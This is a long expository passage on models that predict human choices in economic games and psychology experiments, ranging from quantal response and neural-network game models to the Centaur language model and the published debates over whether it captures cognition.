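Two more games are enough to isolate the third and fourth explanations, but no further game will separate the first two, because they are exact reversals of each other.

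When two explanations predict the same behaviour in every game, choosing between them matters less for prediction than for finding out what people want. *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, an essay on the same problem, argues that people attribute preferences to others in order to satisfy those preferences, not only to predict behaviour. A machine that has to help its partner has to distinguish whether she likes equality or wants inequality and keeps failing to get it.

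The split also affects forecasts when it determines how a model responds to new payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, quantal response equilibrium with a precision of 0.5 treats 34 per cent cooperation as error. Another model could attribute it to 34 people in 100 who dislike being ahead and expect their partners to cooperate. If all the payoffs rise tenfold, each error loses a player ten times as much, so the first model predicts less than 1 per cent cooperation. In the second model, gains and guilt rise together, so it still predicts 34 per cent if expectations stay the same. The equivalent test in the ultimatum game counts against the error explanation, since Henrich and colleagues report that raising the stakes up to 25-fold changes offers by only 1 or 2 per cent.

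### Narrowing the set of explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and that these judgements often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about normal reasoning that they did not learn from observation alone. Behavioural models also contain such assumptions. For example, the logit formula with a positive precision makes the better action more likely, which excludes someone who reliably does the opposite of what she wants.

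This assumption is modest and I see little reason to reject it, but it doesn't prevent subtler errors. If a person repeatedly makes the same mistake, a model that assumes errors are random will treat the mistake as a preference. More detailed assumptions about how people reason could correct this, but people disagree about those assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that individuals change their minds about which choices are rational.

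Data from varied games can distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour in one game. In one poker example, Alice holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and think, from her cards, that she is ahead. Or she may want to please him by losing and think, from his confidence, that he is ahead. Watching her play when she knows his hand would show which explanation is right, assuming she acts sensibly on what she knows.

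Asking players what they expect can also help explain a failed transfer. The player with envy and guilt of 0.8 defects if she expects less than 71 per cent cooperation. If she defects but reports expecting 90 per cent, pessimism can't explain her choice, and either her preferences differ from those in the model or she made a mistake.

Reported beliefs aren't independent of preferences, though. In *Preferences and Beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2011) found that what people would do as second movers influenced what they expected of others. A cooperative person may therefore report that she expects others to cooperate because she would do so herself. When the experimenter asks about beliefs after the choice, as Goerg and colleagues did, her answer may also be partly a justification of that choice.

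### The order of the checks

It makes sense to start with checks that use existing data and interpret motives last, because differences in experience or wording can easily look like differences in preferences.

1. Check that the gap is larger than chance would explain. With only ten new subjects, a model that correctly predicts 60 per cent cooperation could easily see 30 or 40 per cent.
2. Compare first-round choices in the two settings, and find out whether either group had played before. If the gap is absent in the first round and grows later, the likely cause is what happened during the task.
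3. Give the old game, with its old wording, to people from the new population. If the model fails here too, the populations differ, and comparing dictator gifts with ultimatum offers can help to show whether generosity or expectations are responsible.
4. Assign the old and new wordings at random while keeping the payoffs fixed. This is worth doing in both populations, because Goerg and colleagues note that the size of framing effects may vary between them.
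5. If the model has passed so far, change the payoffs or rules one at a time until it fails. Then measure the suspect parameter in a separate task and refit the model to several of the new games.
6. Ask what people expected, and run a version in which only one player chooses. If the gap disappears in that version, the first thing to revise is the model's account of beliefs. If it remains, raising the stakes and swapping the order of the options can help to separate preferences from errors and fixed rules.

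## Collecting data from many games instead of one

With these checks, a modeller can explain one failure at a time. If her best-fitting parameters keep changing from game to game, she can also try to predict the changes, but she needs many games because any two usually differ in several ways. If people's choices imply a precision of 0.5 in one game and 0.1 in another, the reason could be the size of the payoffs, the number of steps of reasoning or the gap between the players' earnings. She can't tell which from those two games alone. With a thousand games, she can look for features that go with low precision and test the pattern on games she has held out.

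### Parameters that depend on the game

To forecast a new game when precision varies between games, the modeller can replace the number λ with a function λ(G) that takes a game's description and returns a precision. Only the function has to be the same in every game, so the model can still make a definite forecast when the precision varies. If the better of two actions in a new game is worth 4 more than the other, the model predicts that 88 per cent of people will choose it when the function returns 0.5, and 60 per cent when it returns 0.1.

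Zhu and colleagues learn this function with a neural network, a flexible formula with many adjustable weights. The network takes the eight payoffs of a two-by-two game and outputs a precision, and the quantal response formula turns that precision into a probability for each action. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the observed choices, so nobody has to measure precision directly. Other networks can set the precision a player expects of her opponent and the shares of people at each level of reasoning.

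### 2,416 two-by-two games

To train the networks, Zhu and colleagues needed games that nobody had picked for being interesting, so they had a computer draw payoffs between 1 and 50. They discarded games in which every equilibrium involves randomising and sorted the rest by how each player ranks the four outcomes. This gave 1,208 games, or 2,416 counting each player's side separately. In December 2023, 4,673 Americans from the online platform Prolific played 20 games each, with a new anonymous opponent every time and no feedback. They made 93,460 choices, about 39 for each side of each game. Each player's bonus was based on one randomly selected game, at one cent per point.

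The table shows how well the main models predicted games held out of training. Completeness is a model's improvement over random guessing as a share of the improvement made by a benchmark network, which predicts choices straight from the payoffs without any theory. The last column comes from a second experiment with 1,008 new people and 500 new games. All the models between the first and last rows allow for risk aversion.

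| | Completeness, per cent | Squared error, held-out games | Squared error, 500 new games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24 | 0.1625 | 0.1680 |
| Level 1, fixed precision | 82 | 0.0218 | 0.0203 |
| Level 2, fixed precision and fixed belief about the opponent's precision | 86 | 0.0182 | 0.0160 |
| Level 2, networks set both | 96 | 0.0109 | 0.0102 |
| Networks set both and the mix of levels | 97 | 0.0096 | 0.0081 |
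| Benchmark network | 100 | 0.0073 | 0.0073 |

(The identical figures for the benchmark network may be a copying slip, since Zhu and colleagues also list identical standard errors for them.)

The figure of 24 per cent for Nash equilibrium (22 per cent in the journal version) overstates how well it predicts. Zhu and colleagues average two measures of accuracy for the other models, but they score equilibrium only on R², which here reflects how closely predictions rise and fall with the observed shares. Random guessing has a squared error of 0.0875, about half that of equilibrium, so equilibrium's completeness based on squared error would be −94 per cent. Equilibrium often predicts that everyone will choose the same action, which produces a large squared error when only 30 per cent do.

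A single fixed precision achieves most of the possible improvement. Letting the parameters vary removes nearly half of the best fixed model's remaining error, and this gain carries over to the 500 new games. Any theory that uses only the payoffs has little room left to improve. With 39 choices per game, sampling noise alone produces a squared error of roughly 0.004, so even the benchmark network can't improve by much more than 0.003.

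Most of the gain comes from letting a player's own precision vary, which alone gives the level-2 model 94 per cent completeness. Varying only the player's belief about the opponent's precision gives 74 per cent, less than with fixed values, so extra flexibility does not always help. On average, the fitted players respond with a precision of 9.3 but expect only 1.1 from their opponents. In Wright and Leyton-Brown's model, people also badly underestimated how reliably others choose the better action, so this odd result has now appeared in two very different collections of games.

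### What makes a game hard

A network with thousands of weights does not explain why precision is low in some games. Zhu and colleagues therefore regressed the fitted precisions on features of the games, using a method that drops features with little predictive value. They combined the remaining features into an index of complexity.

People choose more reliably when one equilibrium gives both players their highest possible payoff. They choose less reliably when equilibrium play takes more steps of reasoning, when payoffs vary more, and when a player's best possible payoff is further above her opponent's. Another feature, excess dissimilarity, measures how much a player has to trade off. If action A pays a or b, depending on what the opponent does, and action B pays c or d, it equals

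|a − c|/2 + |b − d|/2 − |(a + b)/2 − (c + d)/2|

In an example that Zhu and colleagues show to participants, A pays 17 or 30 and B pays 34 or 15. B pays 17 more in the first case and 15 less in the second. The average gap is 16 and B's average advantage is 1, so excess dissimilarity is 16 − 1 = 15. If B paid 18 or 31 instead, its average advantage would still be 1, but it would pay more in both cases, so excess dissimilarity would be zero.

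The second experiment tested the index on the 500 new games. People took longer over games with high complexity scores on the index, and were less sure that they had chosen well. Their choices also responded less to differences in expected payoff. These results support interpreting low precision as a sign of difficulty, but the correlations with response time and uncertainty were only 0.23 and 0.24, so the index accounts for about 5 or 6 per cent of the variation in each. It also captures only a third of the variation in fitted precision. Using the index instead of the network therefore provides an explanation but loses much of the network's predictive power.

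### What the generated games leave out

The 500 new games had new payoffs and new players, but the same generator produced the games, and the players came from the same platform and saw the same kind of table. The test therefore provides little evidence about a new family of games.

The most obvious limit is that the networks take exactly eight payoffs, so they cannot accept a game with three actions or three players. The quantal response formula would work for those games, but its precision parameter would have to come from another source. Nobody played a game twice with the same opponent or learned what an opponent had done, so the data contain no reciprocity or learning. The players also could not communicate, and the highest possible bonus was 50 cents. Games were described only by their payoffs, so the model could not respond to a change in a game's name or instructions.

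The sample also contains very few of the games that matter most for cooperation. In most of the possible types of game, at least one player has an action that is best whatever the other does. To stop these games from dominating the data, Zhu and colleagues generated only three games of each type in which both players have such an action. The prisoner's dilemma is one of these types, so it accounts for about three of the 1,208 games and perhaps 230 of the 93,460 choices. A model could predict all of those choices badly and still be 97 per cent complete.

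### Thirty repeated prisoner's dilemmas

Nay and Vorobeychik's *Predicting Human Cooperation* covers a single family of games in depth, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It combines 168,386 decisions from eight published sets of experiments, which used 30 versions of the game. Average cooperation ranged from 10 to 78 per cent, and the payoffs explain only part of this range. In one set of experiments, increasing the chance of another round from 50 to 75 per cent raised cooperation from 18 to 59 per cent with the payoffs unchanged. In another, making the payoffs random while keeping their averages the same cut cooperation from 60 to 35 per cent.

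Their model has two parts, each a weighted sum of features that a logistic formula turns into a probability of cooperation. One part predicts the first move from the rules of the game. The other predicts every later move from the rules, both players' last moves and the number of the round. If R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting on a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector, the payoffs enter both parts as

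r₁ = (R − P) / (T − S) and r₂ = (R − S) / (T − S)

With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, r₁ is 0.4 and r₂ is 0.6. Raising the temptation payoff from 5 to 6 lowers r₁ to 0.33 and r₂ to 0.5. Other features describe the expected length of the game, whether its length is fixed, whether payoffs are random, and how often the experimenter's computer reverses a player's choice.

Nay and Vorobeychik held out one version of the game at a time, fitted the model to the other 29 and predicted whether each player would cooperate. The predictions were right 86 per cent of the time. Always guessing the same choice would have been right about half the time, since people cooperated in roughly half of all decisions. The model also assigned the observed choices a higher probability than did a variant of experience-weighted attraction designed to forecast new games.

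But for every move after the first, the model was given both players' moves from the previous round. This is a large advantage, because people who have just cooperated with each other usually do so again. The part of the model that uses past moves did almost as well alone as the full model in later rounds, but did poorly in the first. A machine playing a stranger in an unfamiliar game can use only the first-move part, and 86 per cent overstates how well that part works.

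The held-out versions were also usually similar to some in the training data, since one set of experiments supplied eight of the 30 and two others supplied six each. The model's inputs are defined only for this family of games. An ultimatum game, for example, has no temptation payoff, so r₁ and r₂ can't be calculated for it. Within the family, multiplying all payoffs by ten leaves both ratios unchanged, which builds in the assumption that stakes don't matter instead of letting the model learn whether they do.

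### Varying fourteen features of a public-goods game

When old experiments are combined, it is also hard to tell why cooperation differs between two of them, because the laboratory, the year, the instructions and several rules may all differ at once. Integrative experiments avoid this problem. Researchers define a space of possible designs in advance, sample points throughout it, and run them all with the same procedure. Almaatouq and colleagues made the general case for this approach in 2022. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) used it to study whether groups do better when members can pay to reduce each other's earnings, a question researchers had disputed for two decades.

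The researchers described each public-goods game by 14 features, including the number of players (2 to 20) and rounds (1 to 30), the return from the pool, whether players could chat, whether they could see each other's earnings, and whether their money started in their own account or in the pool. Another feature was whether players could punish each other. To measure its effect, the researchers ran the games in pairs that differed only in that feature. The first wave covered 160 pairs, spread evenly across the possible combinations of the other features, and generally ran each game once. The second wave had 20 new pairs chosen at random, with 8 to 12 groups playing each game. In total, 7,100 people made 147,618 decisions.

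The argument for spreading the data so thinly is that features can interact. Even with only two values for each of the other 13 features, there are 8,192 combinations. Longer games made punishment more effective when players could chat, but not when they couldn't. Two laboratories could therefore disagree about whether length matters, and both be right about their own games, because one allowed chat and the other didn't. For a fixed budget, running many combinations once each estimates such interactions better than running a few repeatedly.

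Punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of players' money in the first wave, but it also cost money. Average earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everybody contributes everything. The effect on earnings varied widely between games. In the second wave, punishment lowered earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in one pair of games and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another.

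Alsobay and colleagues then used the first wave to predict how much groups with punishment would earn in the second. Their best model, a regression with interactions between pairs of features, explained 53 per cent of the variation. Its typical error was about 31 per cent smaller than the error from predicting the same average for every game. The average forecast explained 2 per cent of the variation for 53 academics and 5 per cent for 500 laypeople, and none of the 553 people did better than the model. With only 20 test games, the size of the model's lead is uncertain, and the 95 per cent interval for its advantage over the academics' average just includes zero.

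Chat was by far the most useful feature. Shuffling its values between the test games, so that the model received wrong information about chat, increased the prediction error by 60 per cent. Shuffling where the money started added 18 per cent, and shuffling the number of rounds added 11.5 per cent. Shuffling the amount of damage a punishment did for its cost, which many experimenters have studied, made almost no difference. The two-by-two games could not have shown the effect of chat, because nobody could chat in them and only the payoffs varied.

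The model's inputs included the earnings of groups that played the same game without punishment, which made prediction considerably easier. This suits an official who knows how a scheme works now and is considering adding fines. It would not help the researcher with the common fund, who has no data on the new game. The model also predicts a group's earnings rather than what each person will do, so it is not a behavioural model in the sense used here.

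Critics of integrative designs can object that somebody still has to choose what to vary. Alsobay and colleagues kept the population constant, although other work has found that the effects of punishment vary a great deal between populations. They acknowledge this, and suggest that their results probably overstate how well anyone can predict. They regard the 14 features as a first draft, which researchers can revise by dropping features that don't improve predictions and dividing the useful ones more finely. But this procedure can't reveal the importance of a feature that nobody thought to vary.

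Sampling evenly also gives common and bizarre combinations of design features the same weight. The finding that punishment lowers earnings on average applies to this space of games, and may not hold for the groups an official cares about. This objection applies to the average more than to the model, which makes a separate prediction for each combination. A more serious concern is that a regression on design features cannot predict behaviour in another family of games. It can make predictions for a new combination of chat and game length, but it contains no motive or belief that would carry over to bargaining.

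### When a large dataset has its own quirks

Research on risky choice expanded in a similar way a few years earlier. In 2021, Peterson and colleagues published choices13k, a dataset of people's choices between lotteries in more than 13,000 problems, compared with a few hundred at most in earlier collections. They trained a series of networks, starting with ones that had to follow a standard theory and gradually removing the restrictions. *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* summarises the result: the standard theories left much of the variation unexplained even at their best, and the successful account was a mixture of theories whose form and parameters depend on the lotteries. Zhu and colleagues later applied the same idea to games.

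*Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these networks could also predict the older laboratory experiments, one of which had 446 participants and 150 problems. The table shows squared errors, multiplied by 100, on problems held out from each dataset. BEAST is a psychological theory that people choose partly by mentally sampling possible outcomes, with some bias, and partly by comparing expected values.

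| | Laboratory problems | Online problems |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.98 | 2.53 |
| Network trained on laboratory data | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| The same network with added noise | 1.43 | 1.53 |
| Network trained on online data | 1.94 | 1.30 |
| Network trained on BEAST's predictions, then on online data | 1.38 | 1.00 |

The network trained on more than 13,000 online problems had about twice BEAST's error on the laboratory data. It predicted new online problems well, so the cause wasn't ordinary overfitting. Thomas and colleagues call it dataset bias, meaning that the two datasets differ systematically and each model learned the peculiarities of its own dataset.

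The main difference was in easy choices. An even chance of $10 or $5 is better than an even chance of $10 or $4, whatever one's attitude to risk. When one lottery was better in this sense, usually between 84 and 100 per cent of people chose it in the laboratory, and between 62 and 97 per cent online. Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants, whom Peterson and colleagues had recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, were just noisier. They adjusted the laboratory network's predictions by assuming that 27.6 per cent of online participants guess and that the rest respond with log-odds 0.62 times as large as in the laboratory. If 95 per cent of laboratory subjects would choose a lottery, the adjusted prediction is 86 per cent for the online participants who don't guess and 76 per cent overall.

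Two extra parameters closed more than half of the gap between the laboratory network and the networks trained on online data. This is good evidence that noise is an important cause of the gap, though it does not show whether people were careless, tired or confused. The datasets share no set of problems on which to compare the two groups directly, so the diagnosis relies on comparing models. The correction works only for the online data and made predictions for the laboratory almost three times worse, so an analyst has to know which kind of participant she is forecasting.

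The same problem could affect the two-by-two games. Some of their apparent difficulty may be inattention, since people played twenty games in ten minutes for a bonus of up to 50 cents. Players with more time or more money at stake might be more precise in all the games, or mainly in the hard ones. To find out which, researchers would have to give some of the same games to people in other settings, because collecting more games from the same platform wouldn't settle it.

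### Giving the learning algorithm a theory

Training a network on artificial choices generated by BEAST before training it on real ones may be a partial remedy. This reduced the network's errors in both settings, as the last row of the table shows. The theory helped even though the network had thousands of real problems to learn from and BEAST itself predicted the online data poorly.

Forecasting competitions produced another way of combining behavioural theory and machine learning. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) describes one with 270 problems, some of which had unknown probabilities or gave feedback over repeated choices. Seven entries were hybrids. Besides the prizes and probabilities, each gave a learning algorithm the predictions of a behavioural model for the same problem and features that psychologists consider important, such as which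 lottery is more likely to pay more.

BEAST-GB, which Plonsky and colleagues (2025) present in the published version of that paper, uses this approach. GB stands for gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that remain after the previous ones. If BEAST predicts that 70 per cent of people will choose a lottery with a rare large prize, but the trees have learned that its predictions for such lotteries are usually 5 points too high, BEAST-GB predicts 65 per cent. For an unfamiliar problem, the trees may not improve the prediction, but the theory's prediction still changes sensibly with the prizes. According to Plonsky, BEAST-GB predicts better than both purely data-driven methods and other behavioural models.

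Zhu and colleagues place their network inside the formula, where it can change only the parameters, so a player with positive precision always prefers the action with the higher expected utility. BEAST-GB instead uses the theory's predictions as an input to its trees, which can depart from them. This makes it less vulnerable to errors in the theory, but its output is harder to interpret as an account of how people think.

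Behavioural theory helps only where it applies, and BEAST needs prizes and probabilities as numbers. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) studied lotteries described only in words, for example as suiting people who enjoy the chance of a bigger gain. Models without any behavioural theory predicted these choices better than models that added BEAST in several ways. Plonsky argues that people's first choices are idiosyncratic, and that repeated choices with feedback are more stable and easier to forecast. That may be true for lotteries, which stay the same from one choice to the next, but games add the difficulty of another player, who is also learning when the game is repeated.

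### Carrying over a way of thinking

All these models learn from past choices how features of a problem affect behaviour. An alternative is to specify the steps a person takes to work out what to do from the rules, then apply those steps to any game whose rules the person could understand. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries this with a model called the Intuitive Gamer.

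Researchers designed 121 board games, nearly all new to the participants. Two players take turns placing pieces on a grid, and in most of the games a player wins by completing a line. The games vary in the size of the board, the length and direction of the line, and the number of pieces a player may place. In some, the player who completes a line loses.

The model chooses a move by looking one step ahead. It scores each empty square by how much a piece there would advance the player's own line and how much it would obstruct the opponent's. It then turns the scores into probabilities with the same kind of formula as quantal response. To estimate whether a game is fair before playing it, the model simulates about six games against itself and averages the results. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, then four wins, one draw and one loss for the first player give an estimated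 first-player advantage of 0.5.

In one experiment, 238 people judged games from the rules alone. The Intuitive Gamer model explained 81 per cent of the variation in their average judgements, about as much as the noise in the data allows. A model that searches about five moves ahead explained 65 per cent, and one that moves at random explained 47 per cent. In another experiment, 302 people played 40 of the games plus noughts and crosses, making 9,892 moves. The Intuitive Gamer typically gave the moves people made 1.7 times the probability that the deeper model did, and twice the probability that random choice did. It was the best of the three at predicting moves in 37 of the 41 games.

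The model with a fixed depth of one step did comparatively badly on noughts and crosses, which people had experience with, and on some of the games in which completing a line loses. Its advantage was also less clear late in a game, perhaps because people look further ahead when few squares are left. It therefore describes beginners in the opening and middle of a game better than it describes people in general. Similarly, level-k estimates rise with practice.

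The 121 games still belong to one genre, in which both players see everything and one player's gain is the other's loss. Collins and colleagues say that it is an open question which heuristics would work in other kinds of game, including cooperative ones. The modeller has to supply these heuristics, just as she has to supply level-0 behaviour in a level-k model. For a public-goods game, she could still assume that people imagine a few rounds of play, but she would need a new rule for scoring moves, because there is no line to complete and obstructing the other players would be counterproductive. She would have to decide, without evidence from the board games, whether people count progress as more money for themselves, more for the group or a smaller gap between the two.

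## Fine-tuning a language model on many experiments

The board-game model needs a new scoring rule for each kind of game, and the networks that Zhu and colleagues trained accept only eight payoffs. A language model has neither limit, because its input is text and a researcher can describe almost any game in words. It is a program that takes a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first train it on a very large amount of general text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised collection, and a language model fine-tuned on records of human choices is a *fine-tuned behaviour model*.

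The best-known example is Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, say it can predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. This is a broader claim than any made for the other models discussed so far.

### From experiments to training examples

Binz and colleagues built a dataset called Psych-101 by gathering data from 160 psychological experiments and transcribing it into text. In these experiments, 60,092 people made 10.7 million choices. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, starting with the instructions and then listing in order everything she saw, chose and received as feedback. In a task with two slot machines, J and F, the transcript would explain the machines and then report that she pressed J and won 7 points, pressed J again and won 2, and then pressed F. Double angle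 brackets mark each of her choices.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. At each marked choice, the model gives a probability to what the person actually did, using only the text before it. Training lowers the average negative logarithm of these probabilities:

loss = −(1/T) · Σ log Pr(choice t | instructions, everything shown so far, earlier choices and feedback)

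If three choices get probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the loss is (0.69 + 0.51 + 0.11)/3 = 0.44. The rest of the text does not count towards the loss. Psych-101 has about 24 tokens for every choice, so without this restriction the model would mostly learn to reproduce instructions.

To save computation, the researchers left the 70 billion parameters as they were and trained small additions to them. Where a layer of the original model multiplies its input X by a matrix W, the new layer computes

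Y = XW + α·X·L₁·L₂

and training changes only the two narrow matrices L₁ and L₂, while α sets how much they count. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ together contain 128,000. Over the whole model, the additions amount to 0.15 per cent of the original parameters. Training took a single pass through the data, because further passes led to overfitting.

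### Four tests of Centaur

The table compares average loss on four increasingly demanding tests for Centaur, Llama without fine-tuning, and a cognitive model made for the task. Lower is better, and random guessing between two options gives a loss of 0.69.

| | Centaur | Llama | Task-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
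| New structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For the first test, Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants in each experiment. Centaur predicted their choices better than the task-specific models, which included prospect theory and several models of learning from rewards, in all but one experiment. It gave a typical choice a probability of 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the task-specific models. The comparison somewhat favours Centaur. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that researchers usually fit such models to each person, but here everyone in an experiment shared one set of parameters. Centaur could still adapt to each person through their earlier choices in the transcript.

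The second test used a task in which people choose a spaceship, which usually flies to the same planet, and then look for treasure there. Psych-101 contains the spaceship version, and the test replaced the spaceships with magic carpets but kept the same structure. Centaur's lead shows that its predictions don't depend on the familiar words, but not that it could predict a change in behaviour caused by new words, such as the effect of calling a prisoner's dilemma the "Community Game".

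In the third test, people chose among three slot machines. Psych-101 has tasks with two machines and tasks with more than three, but none with exactly three, so the test falls between cases Centaur had trained on. The task-specific model did only slightly better than guessing, which scores 1.10 with three options. But the researchers had fitted that model to a single two-machine task, while Centaur had trained on all 160 experiments, so part of Centaur's advantage probably comes from having more data.

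The fourth test covered logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately kept out of Psych-101. Fine-tuning helped here too, but Centaur's loss was still 1.65, which means it gave a typical answer a probability of only 19 per cent. The items were based on the American law school admission test, whose questions have five options. If the experiment kept that format, random guessing would have had a loss of 1.61, slightly better than Centaur's.

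Another analysis by Binz and colleagues matters more for initial play, because there are no earlier choices to use in a game that people play once. They had Centaur predict each choice without the person's earlier choices in two experiments, one on lotteries and one on choices between smaller early payments and larger late ones. Centaur then only matched the task-specific models instead of beating them.

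### What the model uses in a transcript

The first major criticism of Centaur is that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of earlier choices. If someone repeats her previous choice 90 per cent of the time, a model that uses only this tendency has a loss of 0.33, far better than guessing. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur beat task-specific models even when the transcript described no task, and did worse than them in other tasks without the choice history.

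Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the transcripts of the four tasks in which Centaur had done best. Centaur still beat the task-specific models in two of the four when the researchers removed everything except the choices. It beat them in all four when the researchers removed only the instructions, and also when they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not understand instructions. They also report that it did significantly better with the original transcripts in every comparison, so it was using some of the removed text.

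The false instruction is a weaker test than it seems. Centaur is trained to predict what people did, and the rest of the transcript showed people pressing other keys as well. A human forecaster with the same transcript would soon disregard the instruction too.

A reply came from Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, who trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101. They removed information step by step in 27 experiments and measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained:

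retention = (loss of guessing − loss after removal) / (loss of guessing − original loss)

If guessing scores 0.69, the full transcript 0.49 and the transcript without instructions 0.52, retention is 85 per cent. Without the instructions, average retention for eight of their models was 84 per cent. It fell to −12 per cent when they also replaced the details of what people saw and won with phrases such as "some points", and to −26 per cent when they left little except the choices.

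Past choices alone therefore don't generally explain these models' predictions. Oh and Gobet accept that choice history was enough in two of the tasks the shortcut paper examined, but show that this isn't typical. The negative figures probably overstate the importance of the missing details, though. A model that merely lacks information should do no worse than guessing, so the unfamiliar form of the altered transcripts must have made these models' predictions worse. The experiments also used models of up to 14 billion parameters, not Centaur itself.

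A second test checked whether the models use the order of past trials only when it matters. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out of three objects, and the trials were independent. Shuffling the earlier trials hardly changed the fine-tuned models' predictions. In another experiment, each offer depended on the person's previous answer, and shuffling did change the predictions. A model that always relied on runs of similar choices would not show this difference.

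This is a good answer to the claim that the models ignore the task, but the result for instructions is still worrying for new games. A model can keep 84 per cent of its advantage without the instructions because the later trials reveal most of the information it needs. Before the first choice in a new game, there are no earlier trials, so the prediction has to come from the rules.

### Predicting the next choice and simulating a participant

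Suppose a participant chooses between two slot machines 100 times. Machine A pays out 80 per cent of the time and machine B 20 per cent, until the rates swap after trial 50. She chooses A up to trial 54, realises that something has changed, and chooses B from then on.

A model that always gives a 99 per cent probability to her repeating her last choice correctly predicts 98 of her 99 choices after the first trial. It misses her switch to B on trial 55, but that choice then appears in the transcript, so the model predicts B from trial 56 onwards.

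Suppose the same model now plays the game itself, with its own choices in the transcript instead of the participant's. If it starts with A, there is a 37 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 99) that it never leaves A. In the other runs, it switches at a moment unrelated to the payouts. Its predictions looked good only because the transcript showed the participant's real choices, which corrected the model after its one mistake. A simulation has no such correction, so the model has to represent what made the participant switch.

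Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur in a task like this one. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama did, but when it generated whole runs, it responded less strongly to the swap than Llama. In some runs it never changed machines, and in others it seemed to choose at random. The choices it had to match came from a standard learning model, not from people.

The second task, the horizon task, did use human data. People choose between two slot machines, with either one or six free choices left. With six left, they more often try a machine that looks worse, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted individual choices about as well as a task-specific model, but its simulated runs didn't reproduce this effect. In a third task, which Centaur had not been trained on, people sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. Centaur made considerably more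 errors than people do, and a specialised model predicted and simulated behaviour better.

Binz and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion about the horizon task. In their simulations, Centaur averaged 54.1 points, against 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Similar earnings are weak evidence, since different patterns of choice can earn the same amount. The disagreement about exploration is harder to resolve, because the two groups measured it differently. One estimated how much extra value a player puts on information, and the other compared how often players chose the better machine with one choice left and with six.

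A simulator with these faults may still be useful. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), language-model agents developed theories from experiments on simulated participants, using Centaur to simulate 25 participants per experiment. The paper tests the theories on ten held-out human experiments and concludes that theories from simulated data can generalise to people. This is compatible with the failures Namazova and colleagues found, since a theory can be right about the main pattern in a task even if the simulated data miss other patterns.

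Users often need to simulate a game rather than predict a single round. The model in *Predicting Human Cooperation* needs both players' real last moves to predict any round after the first. Someone who wants to know whether two strangers will still be cooperating in round ten doesn't have those moves and has to use the model's predictions instead, so a wrong guess about one player in round two changes the forecast for both players in round three.

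### Prediction and theory

The broadest dispute is about whether a model like Centaur explains anything. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, argue against inferring human-like processes from human-like output. Aeroplanes and birds both fly, but by different mechanisms. Because the model is trained to match human choices, they expect a good match whatever happens inside it.

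They support this with the spaceship task, on which other language models fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur. These models had not been trained on the task, but their input included information about its structure. Some of the differences in fit were not statistically significant. Binz and colleagues had also found that fine-tuning made the model's internal activity a better predictor of brain scans. Da Pelo and colleagues report that the internal activity of models without this fine-tuning can also predict brain scans well.

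The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Binz and colleagues call Centaur a step towards a unified theory and leave turning it into one to future work. They illustrate how it might help with a task in which people chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. They used a language model to generate a possible rule, which was that people pick the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. On a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

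The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A revised rule that takes a weighted average of the two considerations scored 71.7. It fits as well as Centaur and is easy to understand.

In this example, Centaur serves as an estimate of how predictable the choices are, much like the best predictor in a completeness score. Oh and Gobet recommend the same use and say that their models are not theories of cognition. Even a forecaster who cares only about good predictions would benefit from knowing the mechanism, because it would give her a reason to expect the predictions to hold in a new game. Without it, she has to rely on tests in new settings.

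### Tests on unseen experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, introduce Psych-201, which makes larger tests of this kind possible. It contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people and is about 3.5 times the size of Psych-101. Centaur predicted people's responses on tasks it had not trained on better than the same model did before fine-tuning, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. The standard error was 0.10, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere between 0.08 and 0.48.

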